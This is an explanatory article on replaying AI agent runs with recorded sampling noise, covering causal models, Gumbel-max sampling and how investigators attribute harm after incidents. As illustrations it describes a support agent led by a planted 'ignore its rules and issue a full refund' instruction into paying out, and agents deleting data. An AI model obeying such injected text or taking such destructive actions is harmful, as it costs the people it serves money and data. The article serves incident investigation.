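# Re-running an AI agent: whether there is a fact about what it would have chosen, and what that means for attributing harm

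## An agent's run as a causal model, and the argument that its choices can be settled by replay

An AI agent is a computer program in which a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and operate other programs. Sometimes an agent does damage, such as deleting a database or paying out money it should have kept. People who investigate such an incident need counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened if something had been different. For example, they may need to know whether the agent would have deleted the database if its instructions had been clearer, or whether the data would have survived if the agent had stopped to ask.

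Because an AI agent is software, it can be run again after it makes a mistake, which is impossible with a human employee. If someone has kept the model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how the model responds to text), everything the model read, and the random numbers the program drew, an investigator could apparently change one thing, rerun the program and see what the agent would have done. Whether this works depends on details of how these programs run and on what a counterfactual is.

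### From tokens to actions

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) describes this process as a loop with two parts. A neural network takes the prompt and whatever the model has written so far, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampler then draws one token at random according to those probabilities. The program appends that token to the text and repeats the loop until the sampler draws a special token that marks the end. In this description, the text and the network's weights fully determine the probabilities, and only the sampler is random.

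The sampler needs a source of chance and a rule for using it. One simple rule is to lay the probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1, draw a random number u from that range, and pick the token whose stretch contains u. If "refund" has probability 0.6 and occupies the stretch from 0 to 0.6, and "decline" occupies the rest, then u = 0.55 produces "refund". The number u is the sampling noise, and the function that turns probabilities and noise into a token is the sampler rule. Other rules, such as the Gumbel sampling that Chatzi and colleagues use, calculate the choice differently but pick each token with the same probability. Developers often add a cut-off so that the sampler considers only the k most likely tokens, or the most likely ones that together reach some total probability.

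An agent wraps this machinery in a second, larger loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, facts such as the current folder, and the user's request. The model outputs either a final answer or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. Anthropic documents the same cycle for its own agents, using the example of a user who wants failing tests fixed. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures, reads two files, edits one of them, reruns the tests, which now pass, and reports that it has finished. By the last turn, the context, meaning all the text the model receives at that moment, contains the request, every tool call and every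 result.

The context accumulates until it grows too long, and then both companies' programs compact it, replacing older material with something shorter. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. In Codex, the replacement includes an opaque encrypted item. The context at a given step can therefore differ from the history of the run up to that step, and anyone who wants to reconstruct a choice needs the context itself.

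### The loop as two equations

Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, compress all this into a pair of equations. With small changes of wording they are:

action = f_A(context, agent noise)

next state = f_S(state, action, environment noise)

The function f_A is the network with its weights and the sampler rule, applied once for each token in the action. The agent noise is therefore a list of random draws. The state is the agent's situation, which includes the context and also the files, accounts and people that the context may describe badly or not at all. The function f_S covers everything that responds to the agent, such as a shell that executes a command, a web server, another agent, or a customer who reads an email. The environment noise is whatever else affects the response, from network delays to the customer's mood. Pona and colleagues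 count the weights as part of the state so that they can change them too. If the weights are fixed, they can be part of f_A instead.

Equations of this sort make up a structural causal model. Shpitser and Pearl (2012), in *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested*, give the standard definition: a set of observable variables, a set of unobserved variables (the noise) with a probability distribution over them, and, for each observable variable, a function that computes it from other variables. An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves every other equation unchanged. Forcing an agent's action to be "decline" is an intervention, and so is rewriting a sentence in the agent's context.

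An intervention on its own yields a probability distribution, because the noise could take any value. It describes what tends to happen in runs of a certain kind. A counterfactual concerns one run that has already taken place, with the noise that this run actually had. De Brouwer (2022), in *Deep Counterfactual Estimation with Categorical Background Variables*, puts the difference in terms of time: interventional predictions look forward from what one knew before the treatment, and counterfactual ones look back from an observed result. The computation has three steps:

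1. Infer the noise from what happened (the literature's name for this is abduction).
2. Change the variable in question.
3. Recompute everything downstream with the inferred noise.

An incident like one in Shah's (2026) *Causal Agent Replay* illustrates these steps. A customer-support agent receives a message with a planted instruction to ignore its rules and issue a full refund, and it issues one. For simplicity, suppose the decision depended on a single token, and that "refund" had probability 0.6 with the planted instruction in the context and would have had probability 0.1 without it. Suppose also that the log contains the random draw, u = 0.55, so the draw doesn't have to be inferred. Without the planted instruction, only a draw between 0 and 0.1 would have produced "refund", so the agent would have declined.

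Now suppose that the log has lost u. The refund still shows that u was below 0.6. Every value in that range is equally likely, and only those below 0.1 would have led to a refund under the edited prompt, so the probability that the agent would have refunded anyway is one in six. An investigator who ignored the original run and drew fresh random numbers for the edited prompt many times would get a refund in one run out of ten. The figures differ because one in ten is the rate for agents in this situation, while one in six is an estimate about this particular run from an incomplete record.

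### Why experiments do not fix counterfactuals

No number of experiments can substitute for knowing the equations, as an example with two coins shows. Let X and U be independent fair coins with values 0 and 1. In model 1, Y equals U. In model 2, Y equals X xor U, which is 1 when exactly one of X and U is 1. Only X and Y are visible.

| X | U | Y in model 1 | Y in model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
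| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In both models, the four combinations of X and Y occur equally often when neither variable is forced. Forcing X to 0 or to 1 leaves Y equally likely to be 0 or 1, and forcing Y leaves X equally likely to be 0 or 1. The only other experiment on X and Y is to force both, which doesn't help tell the models apart.

Suppose that X = 1 and Y = 1 on some occasion, and we want to know what Y would have been if X had been 0. In model 1 the noise must have been U = 1, and since Y does not depend on X, Y would still have been 1. In model 2 the noise must have been U = 0, so with X = 0, Y would have been 0. The two models imply opposite values of Y for this occasion, even though they predict the same results for every experiment.

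The example goes back to Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed much of this theory. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) retells his version, in which a player bets on a coin toss. Under one set of rules, the player wins by guessing correctly. Under the other, the player wins whenever the coin lands heads, whatever the guess. Any guess wins half the time under both, but only under the first would a winner have lost by guessing the other way. In *The Causal Description Gap*, Emadi (2026) measures how large this ambiguity can get. With m separate pairs of coins, each of which may follow either equation, there are 2 to the power m models that disagree about counterfactuals, or about a million for twenty pairs. Emadi proves that no number of interventions on the variables can narrow them down, because the models agree on every possible experiment.

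Knowing which variables cause which doesn't help either. *Causal Inference Through the Structural Causal Marginal Problem* (2022) treats the case where the causal graph is known and a single two-valued cause acts on a two-valued effect. On any one occasion, the effect must respond to the cause in one of four ways: always 0, always 1, the same as the cause, or the opposite. Model 1 is an even mixture of the two constant responses, and Model 2 is an even mixture of "same" and "opposite". Both models, and any blend of them, give the same experimental results, but the probability that changing the cause would have flipped the effect ranges from 0 in Model 1 to 1 in Model 2.

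Shpitser and Pearl explain that no experiment can both give a treatment to a person and withhold it from the same person on the same occasion, so none can reproduce the evidence and the contrary action together. Some counterfactuals can still be computed from data. When X has two values, one can compute how often Y would have occurred under X = 0 among the cases where X was in fact 1. That is an average over cases, and it doesn't use the outcome of any one of them. If the investigator also takes into account that Y was 1 in a particular case, data are generally not enough without an extra assumption, such as that raising X never lowers Y, which would rule out model 2.

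Sampler rules raise the same difficulty. If X is an edit to the prompt, U is the sampling noise and Y is the resulting token, the two models become two samplers that nobody could tell apart by using them. Chatzi and colleagues make the general point that several combinations of rule and noise fit the same token probabilities, and each may produce a different counterfactual text. Unlike a doctor, an investigator of software can open the program and look at the rule.

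### Determinate, identifiable, recoverable

"Is there an answer?" can mean several things, and discussions of replay go wrong when they run together.

A question is determinate if the facts leave exactly one correct answer, whether or not anyone knows it. If model 1 correctly describes the world, then Y would have been 1, even though no experimenter could ever find this out.

A quantity is identifiable from a given kind of data if that data leaves only one possible value for it. Shpitser and Pearl define identifiability relative to a class of models and a body of information. They note that one can disprove it by finding two models in the class that share the information but differ on the quantity. The coins are such a pair, so the counterfactual is not identifiable from experiments on X and Y. Adding the equation for Y to the data makes the counterfactual identifiable.

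An answer is recoverable if the surviving records are enough to compute it, but gaps in those records can be hard to notice. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, took snapshots of a test environment for agents in which tools failed at random, with a fixed script in place of the language model. They restored each of 24 snapshots five times, using the seed (the starting value of the random-number generator) assigned to that snapshot, and compared the results with the uninterrupted run. The five copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the uninterrupted run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had not stored the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved that position as well, all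 24 matched. What the original run would do next was determinate all along, but nobody could have computed it from the first set of snapshots, and the agreement among the five copies would have given an investigator false confidence.

### What an investigator may want to know

An incident raises two separate questions. The choice question is what the agent would have done in a different situation, such as whether the support agent would have issued the refund without the planted instruction. The consequence question is what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, such as whether the shop would have kept its money if the agent had declined the refund.

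In the two-equation loop, the choice question is about f_A and the consequence question is about f_S. Shah's software has separate operations for each. To address the choice question, it can edit the history in the agent's context or replace a tool's result, then let the agent decide again. To address the consequence question, it can force the action itself. The software draws fresh random numbers after each change and reports rates, so it does not compute a counterfactual in the strict sense, which would require reusing the run's own noise. The distinction between editing what the agent reads and dictating what it does still applies.

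The choice question also depends on what counts as "a different situation". Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that an investigator can edit what the agent sees while leaving the world as it was, which isolates the effect of the text. But if an earlier mistake also damaged the world, editing it out of the history leaves the agent with a clean history and a broken file system, a combination that might never arise in practice. To learn the mistake's full effect, the investigator has to go back to before it happened and let both the history and the world develop from there.

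The questions can also be cleanly separated only for the first step. If the support agent had declined, the customer would presumably have replied, and the agent's next choice would have depended on that reply. From the second step onwards, any answer about what the agent would have chosen also depends on what its environment would have done.

### The replay argument

The case for replay is an argument about the choice question, and it has five premises:

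1. The agent's choice is a function of its context, its weights and the sampling noise.
2. The records contain the sampling noise of the original run.
3. The investigator knows the sampler rule.
4. The old noise has a definite meaning in the changed situation.
5. The records leave out no other input that affected the choice.

Therefore there is exactly one answer to what the agent would have done, and re-running it with the one change gives that answer.

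Much of this follows the construction of Chatzi and colleagues. They show that the rule and the noise values together determine the counterfactual text. One keeps the original tokens up to the edit, makes the edit, and then generates each later token by applying the same rule to the network's new probabilities and the old noise. The premise about complete records comes from a tradition in software debugging, where the programmer records every input that could vary between runs so that the rest of the program is deterministic. Shah adapts this tradition to agents.

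The fourth premise is that there is a right way to match the original run's random numbers to the tokens in the new one. Chatzi and colleagues mention that starting from the same random seed is not enough if the edited input has a different number of tokens from the original, since the program may then use each random number at a different place in the text. The fifth premise is about inputs that nobody thought to record. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, give a small example from AppWorld, a simulated set of phone and web apps for testing agents. They rebuilt the same recorded run in two ways and got the same printed outputs, database contents and test verdict. They then issued an identical password-reset request in both reconstructions. Both returned the same response but stored different reset codes, because their random-number generators were at different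 points.

The question has a determinate answer only if the first and fourth premises hold. The third supplies the equation that experiments on the coins could not. The second and fifth concern whether the answer can be recovered. If they fail, there may still be a fact about what the agent would have chosen, but nobody can now discover it.

All five together say nothing about harm. Suppose that replay shows beyond doubt that the support agent would have declined the refund without the planted sentence. The shop has lost money because of that sentence only if it would otherwise have kept the money, and perhaps the customer would have written again and persuaded a human colleague to pay. A verdict on harm therefore needs a sixth premise:

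6. There is a definite answer to how the environment would have responded to the changed action, and the investigator can find it.

For a simulated tool, this may be as simple as running f_S again. Shah's demonstrations use mocked tools for this reason and leave real tools with side effects out of scope. For a customer, nobody knows the function or the noise, so often the most we can do is put bounds on the probability of a different outcome.

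## Re-running the agent's choices with recorded random numbers

The first two premises of the replay argument are that an agent's choice is a function of its context, its weights and the sampling noise, and that someone recorded the noise of the original run. Both concern ordinary software, so they are easier to test than most claims about what somebody would have done. Testing them requires knowing how the program turns random numbers into tokens. Most current systems use a rule that is slightly more complicated than laying the probabilities along a line, but it needs only an addition and a comparison.

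### The Gumbel-max rule

Under this rule, the sampler draws a separate random number for every token in the vocabulary, adds it to the logarithm of that token's probability, and picks the token with the highest total:

score of token t = log p(t) + g(t)

The numbers g(t) are independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that statisticians use to model the largest of many measurements. A program can make a draw by computing −log(−log u) from a uniform random number u. Nine draws in ten fall between about −1.1 and 3.0, and an unlikely token can be chosen only if its draw is unusually large.

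It isn't obvious that this picks each token with the right probability. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, include a proof, which shortens to the following. A standard Gumbel draw falls below a number x with probability exp(−e^(−x)). Adding log p to the draw changes this to exp(−p·e^(−x)). For a token with probability p to win with a score near x, its own score must land there, which has density p·e^(−x)·exp(−p·e^(−x)), and every other score must fall below x. The draws are independent and the other tokens' probabilities add up to 1 − p, so the others all fall below x with probability exp(−(1 − p)·e^(−x)). Multiplying the two expressions gives

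p · e^(−x) · exp(−e^(−x))

Everything after the first p is the density of the standard Gumbel distribution, which integrates to 1, so the token wins with probability p. The formula also shows that the winning score has the same distribution whichever token wins, which helps later when the noise is missing.

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) report in *DiFR* that most modern inference engines, the programs that run language models for users, sample in this way because it is faster on graphics processors than adding up probabilities along a line. The default sampler in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, also works this way. The method is compatible with developers' usual settings. The temperature, which controls how random the output is, multiplies the noise, so at temperature zero the most likely token is always chosen and there is no noise to record. A cut-off such as "only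 the 50 most likely tokens" gives all other tokens a score of minus infinity.

Karvonen and colleagues also provide a direct test of the first premise, although they built their method to check that a company selling access to a model really runs the model it advertises. A verifier takes the provider's prompt, output and random seed, recomputes the scores, and checks whether each token in the output has the highest score. More than 98% of the tokens matched. The mismatches came from small differences in how computers round their arithmetic, and typically only two or three tokens were possible candidates. Apart from such rounding, the inputs listed in the premise determine the choice.

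### A choice between deleting and asking

Suppose an agent is cleaning up a server, and its next token will be either DELETE or ASK. The network gives these probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the sampler draws noise of 0.3 for DELETE and 0.5 for ASK. Adding the noise to the log probabilities gives scores of −0.21 for DELETE and −0.42 for ASK. DELETE has the higher score, so the agent deletes the files.

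Afterwards, the developer wonders whether a warning in the prompt would have helped. A strong warning would have changed the probabilities to 0.3 and 0.7, and a weak one to 0.58 and 0.42. For each warning, she adds the recorded noise to the new log probabilities.

| Prompt | Probability of DELETE | Probability of ASK | Score of DELETE | Score of ASK | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60 | 0.40 | −0.21 | −0.42 | DELETE |
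| Weak warning | 0.58 | 0.42 | −0.24 | −0.37 | DELETE |
| Strong warning | 0.30 | 0.70 | −0.90 | 0.14 | ASK |

With the strong warning, the agent would have asked. With the weak one, it would have deleted the files anyway.

When there are only two options, the noise sets a threshold. ASK drew 0.2 more than DELETE, so the agent chooses DELETE only when its log probability exceeds ASK's by more than 0.2, which means a probability above about 0.55. On this occasion, the agent would have deleted after any edit that kept the probability of DELETE above 0.55, and would have asked a question otherwise.

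With new random numbers, the agent would ask in 70% of runs under the strong warning. The developer needs that rate if she is deciding whether to add the warning to future runs.

### Replaying a longer text

Real choices rarely come down to a single token. The model may write several paragraphs of reasoning before it calls a tool, and an edit can change any token along the way, after which the network computes all later probabilities from a different text. Chatzi and colleagues handle this with an algorithm that needs only one addition to ordinary generation: during the original run, the program stores the state of its random-number generator at every token. To produce the counterfactual text, the program then does the following:

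1. Copy the original tokens up to the point of the edit.
2. Insert the edit.
3. For the next position, restore the generator state stored for that position, and use it to regenerate the Gumbel numbers for the whole vocabulary.
4. Run the network on the edited text so far, add the logarithms of the new probabilities to the regenerated noise, and append the token with the highest score.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the highest-scoring token is the one that marks the end.

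If the edit is in the prompt, the program has no output tokens to copy, so it recomputes the entire response. Nothing in the procedure is random, so the same edit always produces the same text.

A replayed response may be longer than the original, and the record then has no random numbers for the extra positions. Ravfogel and colleagues draw new ones for those positions, so the end of the response is again left to chance. A program can avoid this if it is able to continue the original generator's sequence.

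Storing generator states instead of the noise saves much space. Each output token uses one random number for every token in the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 1,000-token response uses 100 million numbers, or about 400 megabytes at four bytes each. Chatzi and colleagues count 16 integers in a PyTorch generator state, so storing one state per token takes 16,000 integers for the same response. Replay takes about as much computation as generating the same number of tokens.

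Some engines make the record even smaller. SGLang, an open-source inference engine, lets a user attach a seed to each request and generates the Gumbel noise from that seed with a hash function, which always turns the same input into the same output. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the same inputs and seed always give the same sample in the engine's deterministic mode. An operator would have to log only one extra number per request, the seed.

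Besides the noise, the record has to include the exact context, the version of the weights, the temperature and any cut-offs. An agent calls its model many times in a run, and each call has its own context and noise. An investigator who wants to edit something at the fifth call can take the first four from the log, but needs complete records for the fifth.

Before relying on such a record, she can check that it belongs to the run by replaying the original prompt unedited and seeing whether the original text comes back. On the model Llama 3.1 8B, a method that Karvonen and colleagues tested reliably detected a wrong seed within a few thousand tokens. Reproducing a short action is much weaker evidence. In the DELETE/ASK example, an unrelated seed would reproduce the deletion 60% of the time.

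### Captain Lyra and Captain Maeve

In 2024, Chatzi and colleagues tried their algorithm on two small models, Llama 3 8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct. They asked Llama for a short fantasy story about a captain. It wrote about Captain Lyra, who finds the legendary Golden Isle. When she reaches for a chest of treasure, the island fades away. She ends up alone, having lost the love of her crew and family.

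They then changed "Lyra" to "Maeve" in the first sentence and had the model write the rest again. With fresh noise, the new story departed from the original after a few words and became a tale about a goddess and the secret of eternal youth. With the original noise, the next sentence stayed the same word for word, and Maeve also reached the Golden Isle after a lifetime of searching. After that the stories differed, and Maeve wished for her lost love, a sailor called Eamon, who came back to her out of the mist.

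Both versions used the same noise, so luck in the later draws can't explain why changing the captain's name changed the ending. The new name changed the network's probabilities, at some point by enough that a different token was chosen, and from there the model was continuing a different text. Other small edits had similar effects. When Chatzi and colleagues replaced the word "sea" with "blue" in the first sentence, Lyra's story also ended happily. An investigator should therefore be careful about generalising from one replay. Even if an agent would have behaved well with a particular warning in its prompt, it might still have misbehaved if the warning had been worded slightly differently.

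In a larger comparison, Chatzi and colleagues had each model answer 2,000 questions from a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They made two separate edits to every answer, replacing one randomly chosen token in the first half and one in the second half with another plausible token. After each edit they regenerated the rest of the answer twice, once with the original noise and once with fresh noise. They compared the results with the original answers using edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other, adjusted for length.

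Reusing the noise produced texts closer to the original for both models, at every temperature and cut-off tested. Llama's texts stayed closer to the originals than Ministral's under both methods. Reused noise also had an advantage, though a smaller one, with the sampler rule that lays probabilities along a line.

These distances show that reusing the noise preserves something of the original run, but they can't show that the replayed text is the true counterfactual, because no one has an independent copy of what the model "would have written" to compare it with. If the program used the Gumbel-max rule and the record is accurate, the replayed text is what the equations give, even if it differs greatly from the original.

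In another experiment, Chatzi and colleagues had Llama invent census records and kept the 114 fictional people who had an income. The men and women had the same median income. The researchers then changed each person's sex and replayed the rest of the record with the same noise. Most of the men would have had the same or a lower income as women, and most of the women would have had the same or a higher income as men. So the model's probabilities depended on sex even though the medians were equal. Fresh noise could also have revealed an average effect, but reusing the noise let the researchers compare each person with a counterpart generated from the same random numbers.

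### When nobody kept the noise

Often the log records what the model wrote but not the random numbers. Shah's replay software, for example, treats the model call as an input it cannot reproduce and records the call's output. That output is enough to reconstruct the original run up to any step, but not to determine what the model would have written after an edit.

Ravfogel and colleagues developed a way to work backwards from the text. At each position, the token in the text must have had the highest score, and this limits what the noise could have been. Their algorithm draws noise at random from among the possibilities, giving each its proper weight:

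1. Run the original model on the original text to get the probabilities at each position.
2. Draw a value for the winning score. Since its distribution is the same whichever token wins, this is simply a standard Gumbel draw when the scores use log probabilities.
3. Draw a score for every other token from that token's own distribution, cut off so that it can't exceed the winner.
4. Subtract the log probabilities from the scores. What remains is a set of noise values that would have produced the text.

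The investigator can then replay the edited prompt with this noise as if it came from the log. If she repeats the procedure, though, she will get different noise and perhaps a different answer. In the DELETE/ASK example, the actual noise was 0.3 and 0.5. Noise of 1.0 and −0.2 would also have led to deletion under the original prompt. But with the strong warning, the agent would have asked under the first pair and deleted under the second. Someone who knows only that the agent deleted the files cannot tell which pair occurred, so the method gives a distribution of answers instead of one.

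With two options, we can work out the distribution as we did for the refund with the lost random number, because the threshold is also equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The agent deleted, so the threshold was below 0.6. With the strong warning, the agent would still have deleted only if the threshold was below 0.3, so there is a 50% chance that it would have asked. With the weak warning, it would have asked only if the threshold was between 0.58 and 0.6, which has a chance of about 3%.

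| Prompt | Would have asked, noise recorded | Chance of asking, only the deletion known | Chance of asking, fresh noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 0% | 40% |
| Weak warning | No | 3% | 42% |
| Strong warning | Yes | 50% | 70% |

Without a warning, 60% of runs end in deletion, and half of those would have ended in a question if the strong warning had been there. The other 40% end in a question and would still do so with the warning. Adding 30% and 40% gives the 70% of runs that end in a question when the developer uses the strong warning with fresh noise.

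Once the random numbers are lost, the investigator can't recover the exact answer, but an estimate of this kind can still be useful. For the weak warning, she can be almost certain that the agent would have deleted the files anyway.

It is harder to tell whether the agent would have repeated a long action, because the uncertainty about each token accumulates. Suppose an action has twenty tokens, each a choice between two options, and an edit lowers the probability of each original token from 0.90 to 0.85. The agent would have kept any given token with probability 0.85/0.90, or about 94%, but all twenty with a probability of only 32%. The original text is still informative, since re-running the agent with new random numbers would reproduce the whole action in just 4% of runs.

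Ravfogel and colleagues used the method to study changes to the model's weights instead of its prompt. In one experiment, they edited the weights of GPT2-XL, an older language model, so that it would place the Louvre in Rome. They had the unedited model continue 500 sentences from Wikipedia, inferred the noise behind each continuation, and replayed it in the edited model. An edit that affected only the Louvre should have left nearly all of the continuations unchanged, but the replayed versions differed from the originals by 10 to 15% in edit distance. When they tried 75 sentences that placed the Louvre in Paris, the edited model moved it to Rome in 54.6% of them and still mentioned Paris in the rest. A developer who has retrained an agent after an incident could use the same technique to estimate whether the new version would have done the same thing.

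Noise inferred from a text always reproduces that text, even if the investigator uses the wrong model or context, because the algorithm selects noise that does. A perfect match therefore doesn't confirm that she has reconstructed the run correctly, as it would with recorded noise.

McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026), in *Gumbel Machine*, infer noise even from essays that students wrote. No language model produced these texts, so there was no sampling noise to recover. The researchers wanted to show students improved versions of their own work, and replaying the inferred noise kept the new version closer to the student's text. On one set of school summaries, it raised a similarity score from 0.31 to 0.56. When they first trained the model on student writing, replaying the noise raised the score from 0.38 to 0.80, but the rewrites failed to match the grades the researchers had requested.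 Training the model further to aim for the requested grade lowered the similarity score to 0.39 and made the rewrites match that grade much better.

McNichols and colleagues state clearly that these counterfactuals describe a stand-in model and can't establish with certainty what the student would have written. They also scale the noise down, to a tenth or a twentieth of its normal strength in their main comparisons, to control how much the new text resembles the old one. That is sensible for a teaching tool, but an investigator can't do the same, because a sampler with weaker noise is no longer the sampler that produced the agent's choice.

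### Shared noise since 2024

The most developed application so far is comparing models. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of two models that are identical copies, though the tester doesn't know this. If the models use the same random numbers, they give identical answers every time, whereas with separate random numbers they differ on some questions, and the tester may need many questions to establish that neither is better.

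Suppose each copy in the example answers a question correctly half the time. Sharing the noise reduces the variance of the difference between their scores from 0.5 to zero. It also helps when two models are merely similar. If they tend to get the same questions right under the same noise, part of the random variation cancels out of the difference between their scores. On standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, Corvelo Benz and colleagues needed up to 75% fewer samples to reach the same conclusions. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) reduces the work further with a method for identifying which responses an evaluator needs to score.

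Sharing the noise changes which answers get paired with each other, but not how often each model gives each answer. The pairing matters when a judge picks the better of two answers. Corvelo Benz and colleagues prove that, with more than two models, the ranking from such contests can depend on whether the models share their noise, even with unlimited data. An evaluator therefore has to decide whether to measure how often each model wins with independent noise or with shared noise.

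Runs can also share noise by accident. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) examines what happens when a tester uses one seed for a whole set of multiple-choice questions, so that every question gets the same random numbers at the same step. If the noise favours the letter B, it does so for every question, whatever answer B stands for. With the model Qwen2.5-7B, the proportions of A, B, C and D answers varied between seeds nearly twelve times as much as they would have by chance. The number of correct answers did not vary more than expected, because the gains and losses cancelled out. An investigator who wants to know how often an agent misbehaves should therefore use a new seed for every run, because otherwise she will partly be measuring the same draws repeatedly.

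The closest thing to a full implementation for agents is in *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone, 2026), which studies an agent that configures a mobile phone network. An operator writes a request in plain language, a language model turns it into network settings, and the model writes a report after the network responds. The operator may then wonder what would have happened if she had phrased the request differently.

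Farzaneh and colleagues keep two lists of Gumbel noise, one for the tokens of the action and one for the tokens of the report. They replay the first list with the new request to find out which settings the agent would have chosen. They then estimate how the network would have reacted and replay the second list to get the report. They know the agent's noise because the program generated it and can keep it, but they have to estimate the network's noise from what the network did.

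This agent makes only one decision before it reports back. In longer runs, an early change alters everything the model reads afterwards, and it becomes less clear which old random number belongs to which new decision. Shah says that reusing the random numbers would help isolate the direct effect of a single step, but considers this hard once the contexts have diverged and leaves it for later work.

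## What else must be fixed: the sampler rule and the matching of old noise to new text

The replays in the last section used the Gumbel-max rule, and the worked examples had only two options. With two options, Gumbel-max and the simpler rule of laying the probabilities along a line give the same chance that a replay makes a different choice. With three or more options, those chances can be completely different. A record of the random numbers is therefore of little use to an investigator who doesn't know which rule turned them into tokens.

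### Same probabilities, different counterfactuals

Suppose an agent finds some old customer records and can archive them (A), ask its user (B) or delete them (C). The network gives these options probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the agent archives the records. An investigator who doesn't have the random numbers from the original run wants to know what the agent would have done if the prompt had mentioned that storage was running out. Adding that sentence changes the probabilities to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5.

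Suppose the program lays the options along a line in the order A, B, C, a method called inverse-transform sampling. In the original run the agent chose A, which occupied 0 to 0.5, so the random number u was equally likely to be anywhere in that range. After the edit, A occupies 0 to 0.2, B occupies 0.2 to 0.5, and C has the rest. Two fifths of the possible values of u now lead to A and three fifths to B. None leads to C, so this agent would certainly not have deleted the records.

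Another program might use the order B, A, C. Then A originally occupied 0.3 to 0.8, and u was in that range. After the edit, B still has 0 to 0.3, A has 0.3 to 0.5, and C has 0.5 to 1. Again two fifths of the possible values of u lead to A, but the other three fifths lead to C, so this agent would never have asked.

Gumbel-max takes a little more work. For the agent to choose A both times, A's score has to beat B's before and after the edit. It does so when A's noise exceeds B's by more than the logarithm of B's probability divided by A's. That ratio is 0.6 before the edit and 1.5 after it, so A beats B both times if it clears the higher hurdle of 1.5. For C the ratios are 0.4 and 2.5, and the higher hurdle is 2.5. The chance of clearing both hurdles is the chance that A would win a single draw against rivals 1.5 and 2.5 times as likely as itself:

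1 / (1 + 1.5 + 2.5) = 0.2

The agent originally chooses A in 50% of runs and chooses A both times in 20%, so it keeps A in 40% of the runs where it first chose A. *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms* (Lorberbom, Maddison and colleagues, 2021) proves this formula for any number of options.

The same formula divides the other 60% between B and C. The agent chooses B both before and after the edit in 1 / (1 + 1.67 + 1.67), or 23.1%, of all runs. After the edit the agent must choose B in 30% of runs, so another 6.9% must come from runs that originally ended in A or C. They can't come from C, because with the noise fixed B can't overtake C when C's probability rises and B's stays the same. So 6.9% of all runs switch from A to B. That is 14% of the runs that began with A, and the remaining 46% switch to C.

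A fourth program might list the options from most to least likely. It would then give A the interval from 0 to 0.5 before the edit and give C that interval after it, so every value of u that led to A would now lead to C.

| Sampler rule | Archive (A) | Ask (B) | Delete (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line, order A, B, C | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| Line, order B, A, C | 40% | 0% | 60% |
| Gumbel-max | 40% | 14% | 46% |
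| Line, most likely option first | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Any of these, fresh noise | 20% | 30% | 50% |

Counting choices made with fresh noise would not distinguish the four programs, either before or after the edit. But the probability that the agent would have deleted the records ranges from 0 to 100%, depending on the program.

Finding the lost random number wouldn't help on its own. If the log shows u = 0.4, all three programs that use a line would have archived the records in the original run. But with the edited prompt, the program with the order A, B, C would have asked, the one with B, A, C would have archived, and the one that sorts would have deleted.

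### Counterfactual stability

Researchers ran into this problem in medicine before anyone applied it to language models. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, asked whether individual hospital patients would have fared differently under another treatment policy. In their example, a patient ends up in state 2 of four possible states. A different treatment would have left the probability of state 2 at 0.25 and lowered that of state 3 from 0.30 to 0.25. But if the states are laid along a line in numerical order, the patient would certainly have ended up in state 3. If states 3 and 4 are swapped in that order, she would have ended up in state 4 instead.

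Moving the patient to an outcome that has become less likely seems perverse, so Oberst and Sontag propose a condition that forbids it, called counterfactual stability. If outcome i happened, outcome j could have happened instead only if the change multiplies j's probability by a larger factor than i's:

new p(j) / old p(j) > new p(i) / old p(i)

Gumbel-max always satisfies this condition. The noise stays the same, so j's score can overtake i's only if j's log probability rises relative to i's. With two options, stability means that making an option more likely never causes the agent to abandon it, which leaves only one possible set of counterfactual probabilities. This is why the problem did not arise in the examples with two options.

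With three options, stability permits a wide range of answers. In the storage example, the edit multiplies A's probability by 0.4, B's by 1 and C's by 2.5, so a run that chose A may switch to either B or C. The first three rules in the table satisfy stability, but the sorting program violates it because it would also turn some deletions into archiving. For this edit, stability fixes the chance of archiving at 40% but allows any chance of deletion from 0 to 60%.

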